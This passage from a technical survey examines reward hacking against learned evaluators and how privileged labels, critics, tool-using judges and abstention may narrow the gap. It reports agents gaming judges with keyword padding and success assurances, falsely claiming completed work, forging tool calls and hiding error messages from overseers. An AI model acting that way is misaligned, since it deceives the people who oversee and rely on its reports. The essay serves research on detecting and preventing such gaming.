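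*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found a similar problem with monitors that penalise coding agents for cheating. Among idealised monitors, higher accuracy on validation data led to better agents after training, but realistic monitors produced worse agents than that trend predicted. Explanatory text around the code misled the language-model judges, as did comments that made overwriting a test look innocent.

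### Success as a form of words

In several recent projects, models exploited cues like these. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learned to simulate software by predicting what a program would return after an agent's action, and a language model judged most of its predictions. The simulator began inserting assurances that the operation had succeeded and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. Its scores rose, but its predictions didn't get more accurate. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation the question asked for.

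The exploit doesn't require reinforcement learning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that improved an agent by rewriting its instructions. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, so the program had the agent open every explanation with a standard paragraph full of them.

Judges differ greatly in how much they lose this way. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents to operate desktop applications, using a judge's verdicts as the reward, and also checked every attempt with fixed rules. With one judge, the agents' pass rate rose by 30.1 percentage points according to the judge and 5.1 according to the rules. With the paper's own judge, the rises were 13.7 and 9.5 points. A third judge was much stricter than the rules from the start, and the rules did not confirm only 2.9 points of its 7.9-point rise.

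These experiments support the last three premises better than the first two, because they don't show that the judges learned from labels made with information they later lacked. Privileged labels can also teach a judge to distrust a cue. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) rewrites a judge's rubric using the true outcomes of agents' attempts, and the judge then works without seeing outcomes. If many failed attempts in the training data came with confident reports, the outcomes will show that confidence is weak evidence of success. But the judge can still rely on cues that those agents hadn't yet learned to fake.

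### When the evaluator could work out the answer

Capable evaluators may be able to compute z themselves, in which case the second premise fails. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tests this in the most detail. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school maths problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was then trained to prefer answers it had accepted over ones it had rejected. It had to answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low.

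| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |

The wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly laid out. When the reward came from the answer key instead, the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy didn't grow, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation.

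Yet the same model could solve 93% of these problems on its own. Instructing it to recompute the answer before judging didn't help much, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the shown answer all along. So the judge could compute z but usually didn't, and the shown answer influenced its verdict.

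This remedy depends on the judge's ability. Zhou also had judges pick the best of 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems. The programs picked by the original judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, passed hidden tests about as often as randomly chosen ones, 29% against 27%. The gap between the share of programs the judge passed and the share that passed the tests grew from 20 points to 59. Writing its own solution first widened this judge's gap slightly, to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same step narrowed the gap for a judge with 8 billion parameters from 38 points to 23.

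Adding more judges helps less than having a judge solve the problem itself. Zhou had models from three families judge the maths answers, accepting an answer only if all three agreed. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. When the panel itself supplied the reward, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73% on a smaller test. The wrong answers also became more convincing to a larger judge that had played no part in training, with its acceptance rate rising from 56% to 85%.

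Zhou's results are about missing computation, but a judge that reads only a login report has nothing to solve. Even if it first wrote down its own guess about the hidden tests, it would be basing that guess on the same report.

### Stating the uncertainty

It might help to have the evaluator report how unsure it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a variance, and lowered a response's score when its variance was high. This greatly reduced how often the models preferred answers that complied with jailbreak prompts over safe ones. It worked because the helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflicted on those answers, which raised the variance.

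The login reports don't provide such a warning. A true-or-false label with a probability of 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.40, and one with a probability of 0.4 has a standard deviation of 0.49. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score gives 0.40 for detailed reports and −0.09 for terse ones, so writing in detail now raises the score by 0.49 instead of 0.40. A filter for unfamiliar inputs wouldn't help either, because half the training reports were detailed. The evaluator's uncertainty reflects how often old reports of each style were false, but not the chance that an agent will change its style.

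### Cues that cost something to fake

The fourth premise fails for any cue that an agent can produce only by doing the work. But a claim to have finished is about the easiest cue to produce. Smyth and colleagues point out that on easy tasks, doing the work and claiming to have done it usually go together. As tasks get longer or more tedious, the work takes more effort but the claim does not. A cue can therefore be reliable on the tasks that produced the labels and unreliable on harder ones.

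For now, an agent's admission of failure is more trustworthy than its claim of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Agents have had little reason to fake an admission, but an evaluator that rewarded modesty would give them one. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours reports that leave things out. They suggest testing an evaluator on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one with too many qualifications.

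A log of the agent's actions is harder to fake than its report, but agents sometimes fake that too. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts. METR found clear evidence of forged tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

None of this proves that flawed evaluators cause agents to overclaim. OpenAI attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful, but Smyth and colleagues didn't test what caused the overclaiming they measured, and they offer another possible explanation. If the training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported, a grader that made no mistakes would have rewarded both the work and the claim, and a model could have learned just to make the claim. It would then report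 work it hadn't done only on later, harder tasks.

### Light optimisation and fresh labels

A small amount of optimisation may do little harm. If only 50 of the 500 terse login reports became detailed, the mean score would rise from 0.60 to 0.62, and 76% of detailed reports would still be true. Even heavier training doesn't always lead to exploitation. When Zhou repeated the maths experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate rose in only three of five runs. The model's error rate also limits the gap, because a judge can't wrongly accept more answers than there are wrong ones. A Qwen model that reasoned before answering was right 84% of the time and ended with a gap of only 9 points.

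In Zhou's coding experiment, using a judge to pick the best of 16 programs nearly tripled the gap, even though this use is common and seems mild. So a developer can't tell from the number of attempts alone whether optimisation is light.

She could label some of the agent's new reports and retrain the evaluator, but the new labels wouldn't give it the missing information. Once the agent has made every login report detailed, an evaluator that sees only the style would learn to score them all 0.6. The scores would no longer be inflated, but the evaluator couldn't tell good reports from bad, and its squared error would be 0.24 instead of the original 0.20. If the reports had some other visible cue, the evaluator would learn to use it, and the agent could then start to exploit that cue.

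They can also mislead a developer about which evaluator to replace. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider tasks with two requirements. Suppose a repair has to run without crashing and also fix the bug, and a perfect checker covers only the crashes. The developer measures how well the checker separates fully successful repairs from failed ones. The checker scores successful repairs above those that crash and ties them with those that run but leave the bug, so if q is the share of failed repairs that run,

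AUC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

Early on, q might be 0.3, giving an AUC of 0.85. Once the agent has learned to avoid crashes, q might be 0.97, and the AUC falls to 0.515. The checker is still perfect at its own task but now looks useless. In one of Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, the AUC of a perfect answer-format checker fell from 0.922 to 0.519 as a maths model improved.

Retraining the checker at that point can damage it, because the agent's new work contains almost no crashes to learn from. When Cieślak and Łubiński retrained checkers this way in a study of heart recordings, the checkers became worse at judging the output of other models. Keeping old failures in the training set prevented this.

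### When the labeller sees too little

In the login case, the labeller sees everything relevant and the reward model doesn't. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the reverse case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, where the agent sees everything and the human labeller sees only part of what it did. She compares runs by how good she believes they were, and the agent trains on a reward learned from her comparisons. The paper proves that this favours whatever looks best to her and describes two ways the training can go wrong.

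In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that uses it. The labeller sees only the terminal log. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that discards error messages. She sees an error if a normal installation fails, but if the agent discarded the errors, she sees nothing about CUDA and can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Unless she is suspicious enough, she prefers the log without the error, and the agent learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*.

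In the other example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, nothing is printed when NumPy installs correctly, but the agent can choose a verbose setting that prints a long log the labeller would rather not read. If she suspects that silence means the agent skipped the job, she rewards the long log, and the agent learns to produce it every time. This is *overjustification*, in which an agent gives up some real value to avoid looking worse than it is. If she is instead too ready to assume that silence means success, the agent learns to skip installing NumPy.

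The exact definitions use two averages over the agent's runs. E⁺ is the average amount by which runs look better than they are, counting zero for the rest, and E⁻ is the average amount by which they look worse. Then

average apparent value − average true value = E⁺ − E⁻

If one behaviour looks best but is not, and another is best but does not look it, the first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second. Apparent value minus true value is therefore larger for the first, so its E⁺ must be higher, its E⁻ lower, or both. A higher E⁺ together with a higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with a lower true value is overjustification, so at least one of the two must occur. This is the main theorem of Lang and colleagues for cases where the same events always produce the same log.

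This algebra also applies when the reward model is what lacks information, as long as its scores are on the same scale as the true values. In the login case, the score is the apparent value and the label is the true value. Before training, E⁺ and E⁻ are both 0.20, so they cancel and the mean score is right. After training, E⁺ is 0.32 and E⁻ is 0.12, so the mean score is 0.2 too high. Compared with the old agent, the new one shows deceptive inflation. If writing long reports also took time from the repairs, it would show overjustification too. Scores learned from comparisons don't generally have the right scale, so the equation doesn't apply to them directly.

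Lang and colleagues note that a labeller who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would judge its average performance correctly even without seeing anything. The evaluator retrained on fresh login labels is in much the same position when it scores every report 0.6.

The result on *ambiguity* doesn't carry over to evaluators trained on labels made with information they lack. In the ambiguity case, the labeller lacks the information too. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded the errors, so even an algorithm that knew her beliefs exactly couldn't work out from her choices how she would value those two outcomes separately. There are also no correct labels to compare the evaluator's scores with. When the labeller has seen the hidden test results, her labels reflect that information, so the developer can compare the evaluator's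 scores with them and find where it goes wrong.

### Telling a blind spot from other errors

When an evaluator is simply unreliable, training on its scores may only slow progress. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an evaluator's error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on other features of the question or answer. They trained two models on sums with several decimals and added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. With correct rewards, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

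Random errors by the checker slowed the models' learning but hardly affected their final performance. Consistently rejecting some correct answers had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. When it rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

Consistently accepting wrong answers was much more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy rose for a while and then stalled below its normal level. When the word was "python", one model learned to write Python-like code and invent its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The initial error rate didn't predict the damage. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low did less harm than one that accepted errors in only one direction, even though the one-directional checker made fewer mistakes at the start.

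*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found less tolerance for noise. The model had to name the facts that determined a computer's decision to allow or block an action, and a program could score each explanation exactly. The score started at 0.731 and averaged 0.871 after training on this exact reward. One flawed reward checked only whether the named facts were enough to settle the decision, so naming extra facts carried no penalty. The model learned to pad its lists, and its true score fell to 0.667 while its score under the flawed reward was 0.940. Training on a reward computed with 15% of the facts randomly misread was about as harmful, with a true score of 0.678, but in that case the noisy score was lower than the true one.

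The padding appeared again in repeats of the experiment with other software and models. The harm was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 in the original experiments, and the difference is unexplained.

Random error can therefore be distinguished from a blind spot by tracking the share of wrong answers the evaluator accepts, which stays constant throughout training if the errors are random but rises under a blind spot as the model finds the cue. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment with approximate answers, it reached nearly 100% by the fiftieth training step. Errors from a blind spot also share a feature and lie in the same direction, like the 400 false reports that all score 0.8 because they are detailed.

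An evaluator that lacks skill makes errors in both directions on hard cases. This problem can be recognised because a stronger evaluator gets those cases right from the same input. A model in training can turn lack of skill into a blind spot, as happened with the maths answers in Zhou's experiment, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks whether a model is exploiting its training judge by having that judge and a stronger one from another family grade the model's answers every 20 training steps. If the gap between their scores widens during training, that suggests exploitation, whereas a judge that is always too generous by the same amount produces only a constant gap. This test can miss a blind spot the judges share. If both read only the login reports, both could raise their scores as the reports became more detailed, and the gap would not widen. Running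 the hidden tests on a sample of the newest high-scoring reports would show that only 60% of them are true.

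## Ways to narrow the gap or measure it

The login evaluator has a blind spot because it works without the hidden tests. If the developer needs scores only while the agent is training, she can keep the tests and score every attempt with them, so no evaluator has to work without z. This is possible only on tasks that have tests, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each such task.

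### Critics that stay in training

In reinforcement learning, an agent may write thousands of tokens and earn a single reward, R, at the end. Many methods therefore train a *critic*, a model that estimates at each point how much reward the agent will earn on average from there. (CriticGPT, which writes critiques, is a different kind of model.) Each token then gets an

advantage = R − V(s, z)

where s is everything the agent has read and written so far and V is the critic's estimate. Training makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting V removes the part of the reward that was predictable before the token, which makes the signal less noisy. The developer discards the critic after training, so it can read z even though the agent can't.

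The information in z must not reveal the outcome or the action the agent is about to take, because either would remove the training signal. Suppose the login agent chooses equally often between two repairs, and the hidden tests pass 80% of the time with repair A and 20% with repair B. A critic given only these facts predicts 0.5. The average advantage is then +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B, so the agent learns to choose A. If z includes the outcome, the critic predicts 1 for every pass and 0 for every failure, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. If z reveals only which repair the agent is about to choose, the critic predicts 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and both average advantages are again zero.

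Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, call it necessary that, given s, the critic's extra information be independent of the agent's next action. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, more accurately call this condition sufficient. A popular method breaks the condition by subtracting the average reward of K attempts at the same problem, including the attempt it is scoring, but this only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, (K − 1)/K.

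A reference answer meets the condition because the problem fixes it in advance. Other attempts at the same problem, with their rewards, also meet it. In the login case, the critic may read the code of the hidden tests, but not the results of running them on the finished repair. If the developer were instead training a judge to assess the finished report, the critic could see those results too, because they were fixed before the judge started writing. The judge might learn faster, but it would still see only the report.

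Manvi and colleagues tested the effect of showing a critic the outcome. Their main critic is given other attempts at the same maths problem, along with their rewards. They trained three more critics to reproduce its estimates, then compared the estimates token by token on new attempts. The correlation was 0.57 for a critic with no extra information, 0.70 for one given the correct answer, and zero for one given the whole attempt and its reward. That last critic also had a training loss of zero, the lowest of the three, so a developer choosing by training loss would have picked it.

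They then used their main critic to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,024 attempts. The table gives its accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, averaged over 32 runs.

| What the advantage relied on | Ordinary critic | Privileged critic |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the final reward | 17.3% | 16.6% |
| Changes in the critic's estimate from token to token | 11.5% | 29.3% |

The model scored 9.5% before training and 19.0% after training with group averages instead of a critic. So the privileged critic helped a lot, but only when training relied on it almost completely. Relying on it that much also means the critic's errors can steer the agent in the wrong direction, which they can't do when the advantage is R − V. Manvi and colleagues kept the critic fixed and trained the agent only once, so they didn't test whether an agent would learn to exploit those errors over a longer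 run.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) tested a critic that saw the reference answer, and the results on maths problems depended on the amount of data. On 1,460 problems, showing the critic the answer made the agent's training reward rise faster. The agent's accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then declined, which suggests overfitting. On about 40,300 problems, the same change improved both training and AIME accuracy. On open-ended requests scored with rubrics, showing the critic the rubric made its estimates more accurate but didn't improve the agent.

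Venkatraman and colleagues found the largest benefit on Sudoku, where the agent filled in one cell per turn and the critic saw the solved grid. A Sudoku puzzle determines its solution, so the grid saved the critic computation but added no information. The privileged critic also led to the highest reward in their other three comparisons, one of which showed it other attempts instead of an answer. The rewards were measured during training and averaged over two or three runs, so they don't show whether the overfitting that Qi and colleagues saw would also occur here.

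A privileged critic that meets the condition is safer than self-distillation in one respect, because it changes only how noisy the reward is, while a self-distillation teacher changes what the student learns to write. (TRAM likewise discards the part of the network that reads z.) Unlike a self-distillation teacher, however, the critic can't use comments on the finished attempt. It also needs its own processors and memory, which neither of the two August 2026 papers, *Le Critique* and *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, counts when comparing critics with group averages.

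### A judge that keeps the annotations

The independence condition applies to the critic but not to the reward, which has to depend on what the agent did. A judge that supplies rewards can therefore read anything the developer has. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used this freedom to train agents that write messages and posts for a user. The agent has seen the user's emails, calendar and other records, and has to include what the task needs without revealing anything inappropriate.

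For each of 1,350 scenarios, people compared two sample responses, marked whether each leaked private information or omitted something relevant, and explained why. Tamber and colleagues turned these annotations into rewards in two ways. First, they trained a reward model on the annotations, which then scored new responses without seeing any annotations. Second, they had an untrained copy of the agent's base model compare new responses with the scenario's annotations in view. The table gives the share of responses with neither a leak nor an omission on 200 test scenarios.

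| Agent | Before training | Trained reward model | Base model with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron, 4 billion parameters | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The base model with annotations produced the better agent every time. Without annotations, the same base models predicted people's preferences about as well as chance, and using them as the reward made the agents worse than before training.

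The trained reward models predicted 77% to 83% of people's preferences on test pairs, but agents trained with them omitted relevant information in about 60% of responses, compared with about half for agents trained with the annotated judge. Access to annotations doesn't explain all of this difference. Tamber and colleagues left the omission labels out of the reward models' training because there were too few of them, and the reward models were never given the written explanations. The final test may also favour the annotated judge, since the two models that graded the agents were given human annotations too.

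A smaller check supports the method more directly. The researchers carefully labelled 60 responses themselves and measured how well four frontier judges agreed with those labels. When the judges could see annotations of the other response in each pair, but not of the one they were judging, their average kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.54 for leaks and from 0.29 to 0.37 for omissions.

The method needs at least two annotators for every training scenario. The judge also has to make 12 comparisons per scenario, because it compares every pair among four attempts in both orders. The method can't help a monitor that has to judge a scenario nobody has annotated.

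### Giving the evaluator tools

An evaluator used after training may be able to get some of z itself. If the overseer ran code or searched the web to make her labels, the developer can let the evaluator do the same.

A tool helps a judge only if the judge can use it. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained judges to write and run short Python programs before deciding which of several responses was best. The labels for the roughly 26,000 training comparisons came from people, answer keys or checking programs. The judge saw no reference answer. It earned full reward for a correct verdict with error-free code in the right format, a tenth of that for a correct verdict alone, and nothing for a wrong one. The table gives accuracy on pairs of responses from five reasoning, coding and instruction-following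 benchmarks, where guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | No tool | Tool without training | Tool with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 60.4% | 60.8% | 76.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |

In one test, the task was to write a letter in all capitals that used the letter O at least 40 times. The trained judge's program counted 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second, and found that the second wasn't all in capitals. An untrained judge without this tool counted 23 and 20 by reading, then chose the second response.

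Some of the gain in the table comes from training the model to judge rather than from code execution. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data without code execution. The judge with code execution did better on reasoning and instruction-following, while the one without it did slightly better on chat and safety, where there is little to compute.

These judges learned from rewards for their verdicts, so they didn't have to copy a teacher that already had the answer. The best version of the 4-billion-parameter judge learned without any teacher's examples, which fits the evidence on the imitation gap.

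Web search helps with facts the judge doesn't know. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a system that splits a response into single claims and searches for evidence on each. They tested it on pairs of long factual answers, having planted errors in one answer of each pair. A GPT-4o judge with a simple prompt picked the better answer 63% of the time without the system and 81% with it. With a more detailed prompt, which told the judge to write its own answer first, accuracy was 78% without search and 80% with it. So for this model, the detailed prompt alone improved accuracy almost as much as search did. The gains varied by task, and tools didn't always help.

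The judge still has to interpret what it finds. In Findeis and colleagues' system, the language model decides whether the search results support a claim, and nothing checks the web pages. The search steps also used most of the computing power in their experiments.

An evaluator checking an agent's repair to login code could write its own tests if it had the code and a way to run it. If the repair fails only on an unusual password, the evaluator would no longer lack the information to find the fault, but it would still have to work out that such a password is worth trying. The same tool wouldn't help an evaluator that had no access to the code, and no tool can supply an outcome that hasn't happened yet, a fact that nobody recorded or an intention that someone kept private.

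### Teachers who hold back

A developer can have the overseer use less of her information instead of giving the evaluator more. *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) describes a *constrained privileged expert*, which uses z only as far as the student could plausibly follow. At each step, it keeps its probabilities for the next action as close as possible to those of an expert who knows z, while staying within a distance δ of those of an equally skilled expert who doesn't. Both distances are KL divergences.

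Suppose an agent is looking for a phone. The expert without z tries the desk first 30% of the time. The privileged expert knows the phone is on the desk and goes there almost every time. With δ = 0.2, using natural logarithms, the constrained expert goes to the desk about 61% of the time. If the phone were in the fridge, where the expert without z looks first only 1% of the time, the constrained expert would go there about 12% of the time. The constrained expert's advice therefore mostly strengthens choices that a student could learn to make for good reasons.

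Choudhury and Sodhi prove a lower limit on the performance of the best student from repeated rounds of training:

student's average reward ≥ constrained expert's average reward − H × (√(2δ) + γ)

H is the largest loss a single wrong action can cause when the constrained expert uses the privileged information to recover from it, and γ is a learning error that shrinks with more rounds. Increasing δ makes the expert more effective but harder to copy. The best value lies between the extremes, but the theorem doesn't determine it. The theorem also assumes that the student could learn to act like the constrained expert without z, so that expert needs to be good at searching.

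In practice, Choudhury and Sodhi don't calculate δ. They instruct the teacher, GPT-4o, to use what it knows (z) without revealing it. For example, if it knows that a phone is on desk 1, it should advise the student to try desks because people often leave phones there. In a text game about household tasks, they wrote five versions of this instruction, from hardly using z to using it freely, and trained a student for one round with each. The student completed 65.7% of tasks before this training. Afterwards, it completed 73.1% with the most restrained teacher, about 91% with the middle one and 5.2% with the least restrained. These results come from one game and one round of training, and nobody knows what values of δ the five instructions correspond to.

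The teacher has to correct the student's own failed attempts, so each round requires running the student again and generating long corrections. Still, a strong teacher may not be essential. When the student's own model acted as the privileged teacher in the same game, success rose to 82.1% after one round and 91.8% after two.

If a judge evaluates login reports, a restrained teacher might know which test failed but advise the judge to run the function that handles passwords, explaining only that login bugs are often there. None of these experiments trained a judge this way. Holding back also doesn't help a judge that can't investigate, because the teacher has no better action to recommend.

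Another remedy is adaptive weighting, in which the student copies the teacher only where it can follow. A third is to infer the teacher's goal and let the student find its own way to reach it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. Opening the door to the gold scores 10, and opening the door to the tiger scores −100. The teacher knows which is which and opens the right door. A student that copies the teacher opens a door at random and averages −45. A student that pursues the teacher's goal can listen at a door first, which scores −1, and finish with 9 if it always hears the tiger correctly.

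The teacher never listens, so its behaviour gives no evidence of how large the penalty for listening should be, and the developer has to supply an estimate. Vuorio and colleagues combine this estimate with rewards inferred from the teacher's choices, then have the student practise in a simulator. For a judge, the developer would estimate the cost of running a test or a search, which they usually know. But the method also requires a simulator and a suitable list of features for calculating rewards, which would be hard to provide for open-ended judging.

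### Forecasts and abstention

When nobody could have z at the time of judging, the right answer is the average over the possible values of z. *Future-as-Label* trains a language model to forecast news events from articles published before a cutoff date. A separate model with access to later articles determines what happened. If the forecast probability is p, the reward is log p if the event occurred and log(1 − p) if it didn't. This is log loss with the sign reversed, so it is a proper score.

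After training on 5,120 questions, the 32-billion-parameter model forecast 293 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. The untrained model's score was barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. The median of seven untrained forecasts scored 0.239, and a model about seven times larger scored 0.211. Training also reduced the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened from 0.22 to 0.10.

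The labels take little human work, since a program writes and resolves the questions, but a developer must either find old events that the model hasn't read about or wait for new ones. The method discards questions that the resolving model can't settle with confidence, so it may leave out the kinds of event that are hardest to label.

An evaluator's probability that a report is true can help a developer decide when to ask for tests, even though a login agent, unlike a news event, can adapt to its evaluator. Suppose that accepting a false report or rejecting a true one carries a loss of 4, and that writing and running tests carries a loss of 1. The table gives the expected loss per report before the agent has trained against the evaluator's scores.

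| Style | Accept | Reject | Run tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, 80% true | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Terse, 40% true | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1 |

The evaluator should accept detailed reports and abstain on terse ones, passing them on for testing. For 500 reports of each kind, this costs 900, compared with 1,200 if the evaluator could not abstain.

Once the agent has learned to write every report in detail, the evaluator never abstains and accepts them all, though only 60% are true. The cost for 1,000 reports rises to 1,600, more than the 1,000 it would have cost to test every report. Abstention doesn't protect against false reports that score well, so the developer also has to test some of the reports the evaluator would accept.

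### Measuring the gap

None of the studies discussed so far measured every step from privileged labels to a blind spot. The following test, which combines their methods, would show a developer how much her privileged labels improve an evaluator and whether the improvement lasts when an agent trains against the evaluator.

1. **Label the same items with and without z.** The overseer labels each item from x alone, then again with z. She should relabel some items without z as well, to find out how often her labels change by chance. A further sample with an irrelevant z, such as the answer to another question, would show whether extra material affects her labels whatever it contains.
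2. **Train one evaluator on each set of labels.** Both start from the same model and see only x. *ScalePRM* made a similar comparison when it trained verifiers on labels from checks with and without the answer. The developer should repeat the training several times, since small differences may be due to chance.
3. **Compare them on new items where z changes the label.** Most items may get the same label either way, so overall accuracy can hide the difference. The items where the label doesn't change matter too, because an evaluator that has merely become stricter may do better on the first group and worse on the second.
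4. **Repeat the comparison on optimised outputs.** The developer trains an agent against each evaluator, then has the overseer label a sample of the new outputs with z. The sample should include both random outputs and the highest-scoring ones.

The login reports show why the third step needs care. Suppose that without test results, the labeller marks every detailed report true and every terse one false. The test results then change 300 of her 1,000 labels, because 100 detailed reports are false and 200 terse ones are true. An evaluator trained on her original labels gets all 300 wrong. One trained on the privileged labels scores detailed reports 0.8 and terse ones 0.4, so with a threshold of 0.5 it makes the same 300 errors. Its squared error is 0.20 instead of 0.30 because its scores are closer to how often each style of report is true, but it still can't tell which reports are the exceptions.

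If the evaluator also read the code, it might get some of the 300 right. The developer could then try a stronger model or add a tool and see how many more it gets right. She should also have someone independently check a sample of the changed labels, or she might reward an evaluator for reproducing the overseer's mistakes.

The fourth step can be done with few labels. With a random sample of 100 high-scoring login reports, the developer could estimate what share are true, to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to detect the fall from 80% to 60%. Training an agent against each evaluator takes far more resources. A less demanding test is to have the evaluator pick the best of 16 attempts, which was enough to expose the judge's flaws in Zhou's coding experiment. But selection can only find exploits that the agent already produces by chance, so passing this test is weak evidence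 of what an agent might learn over a long training run.
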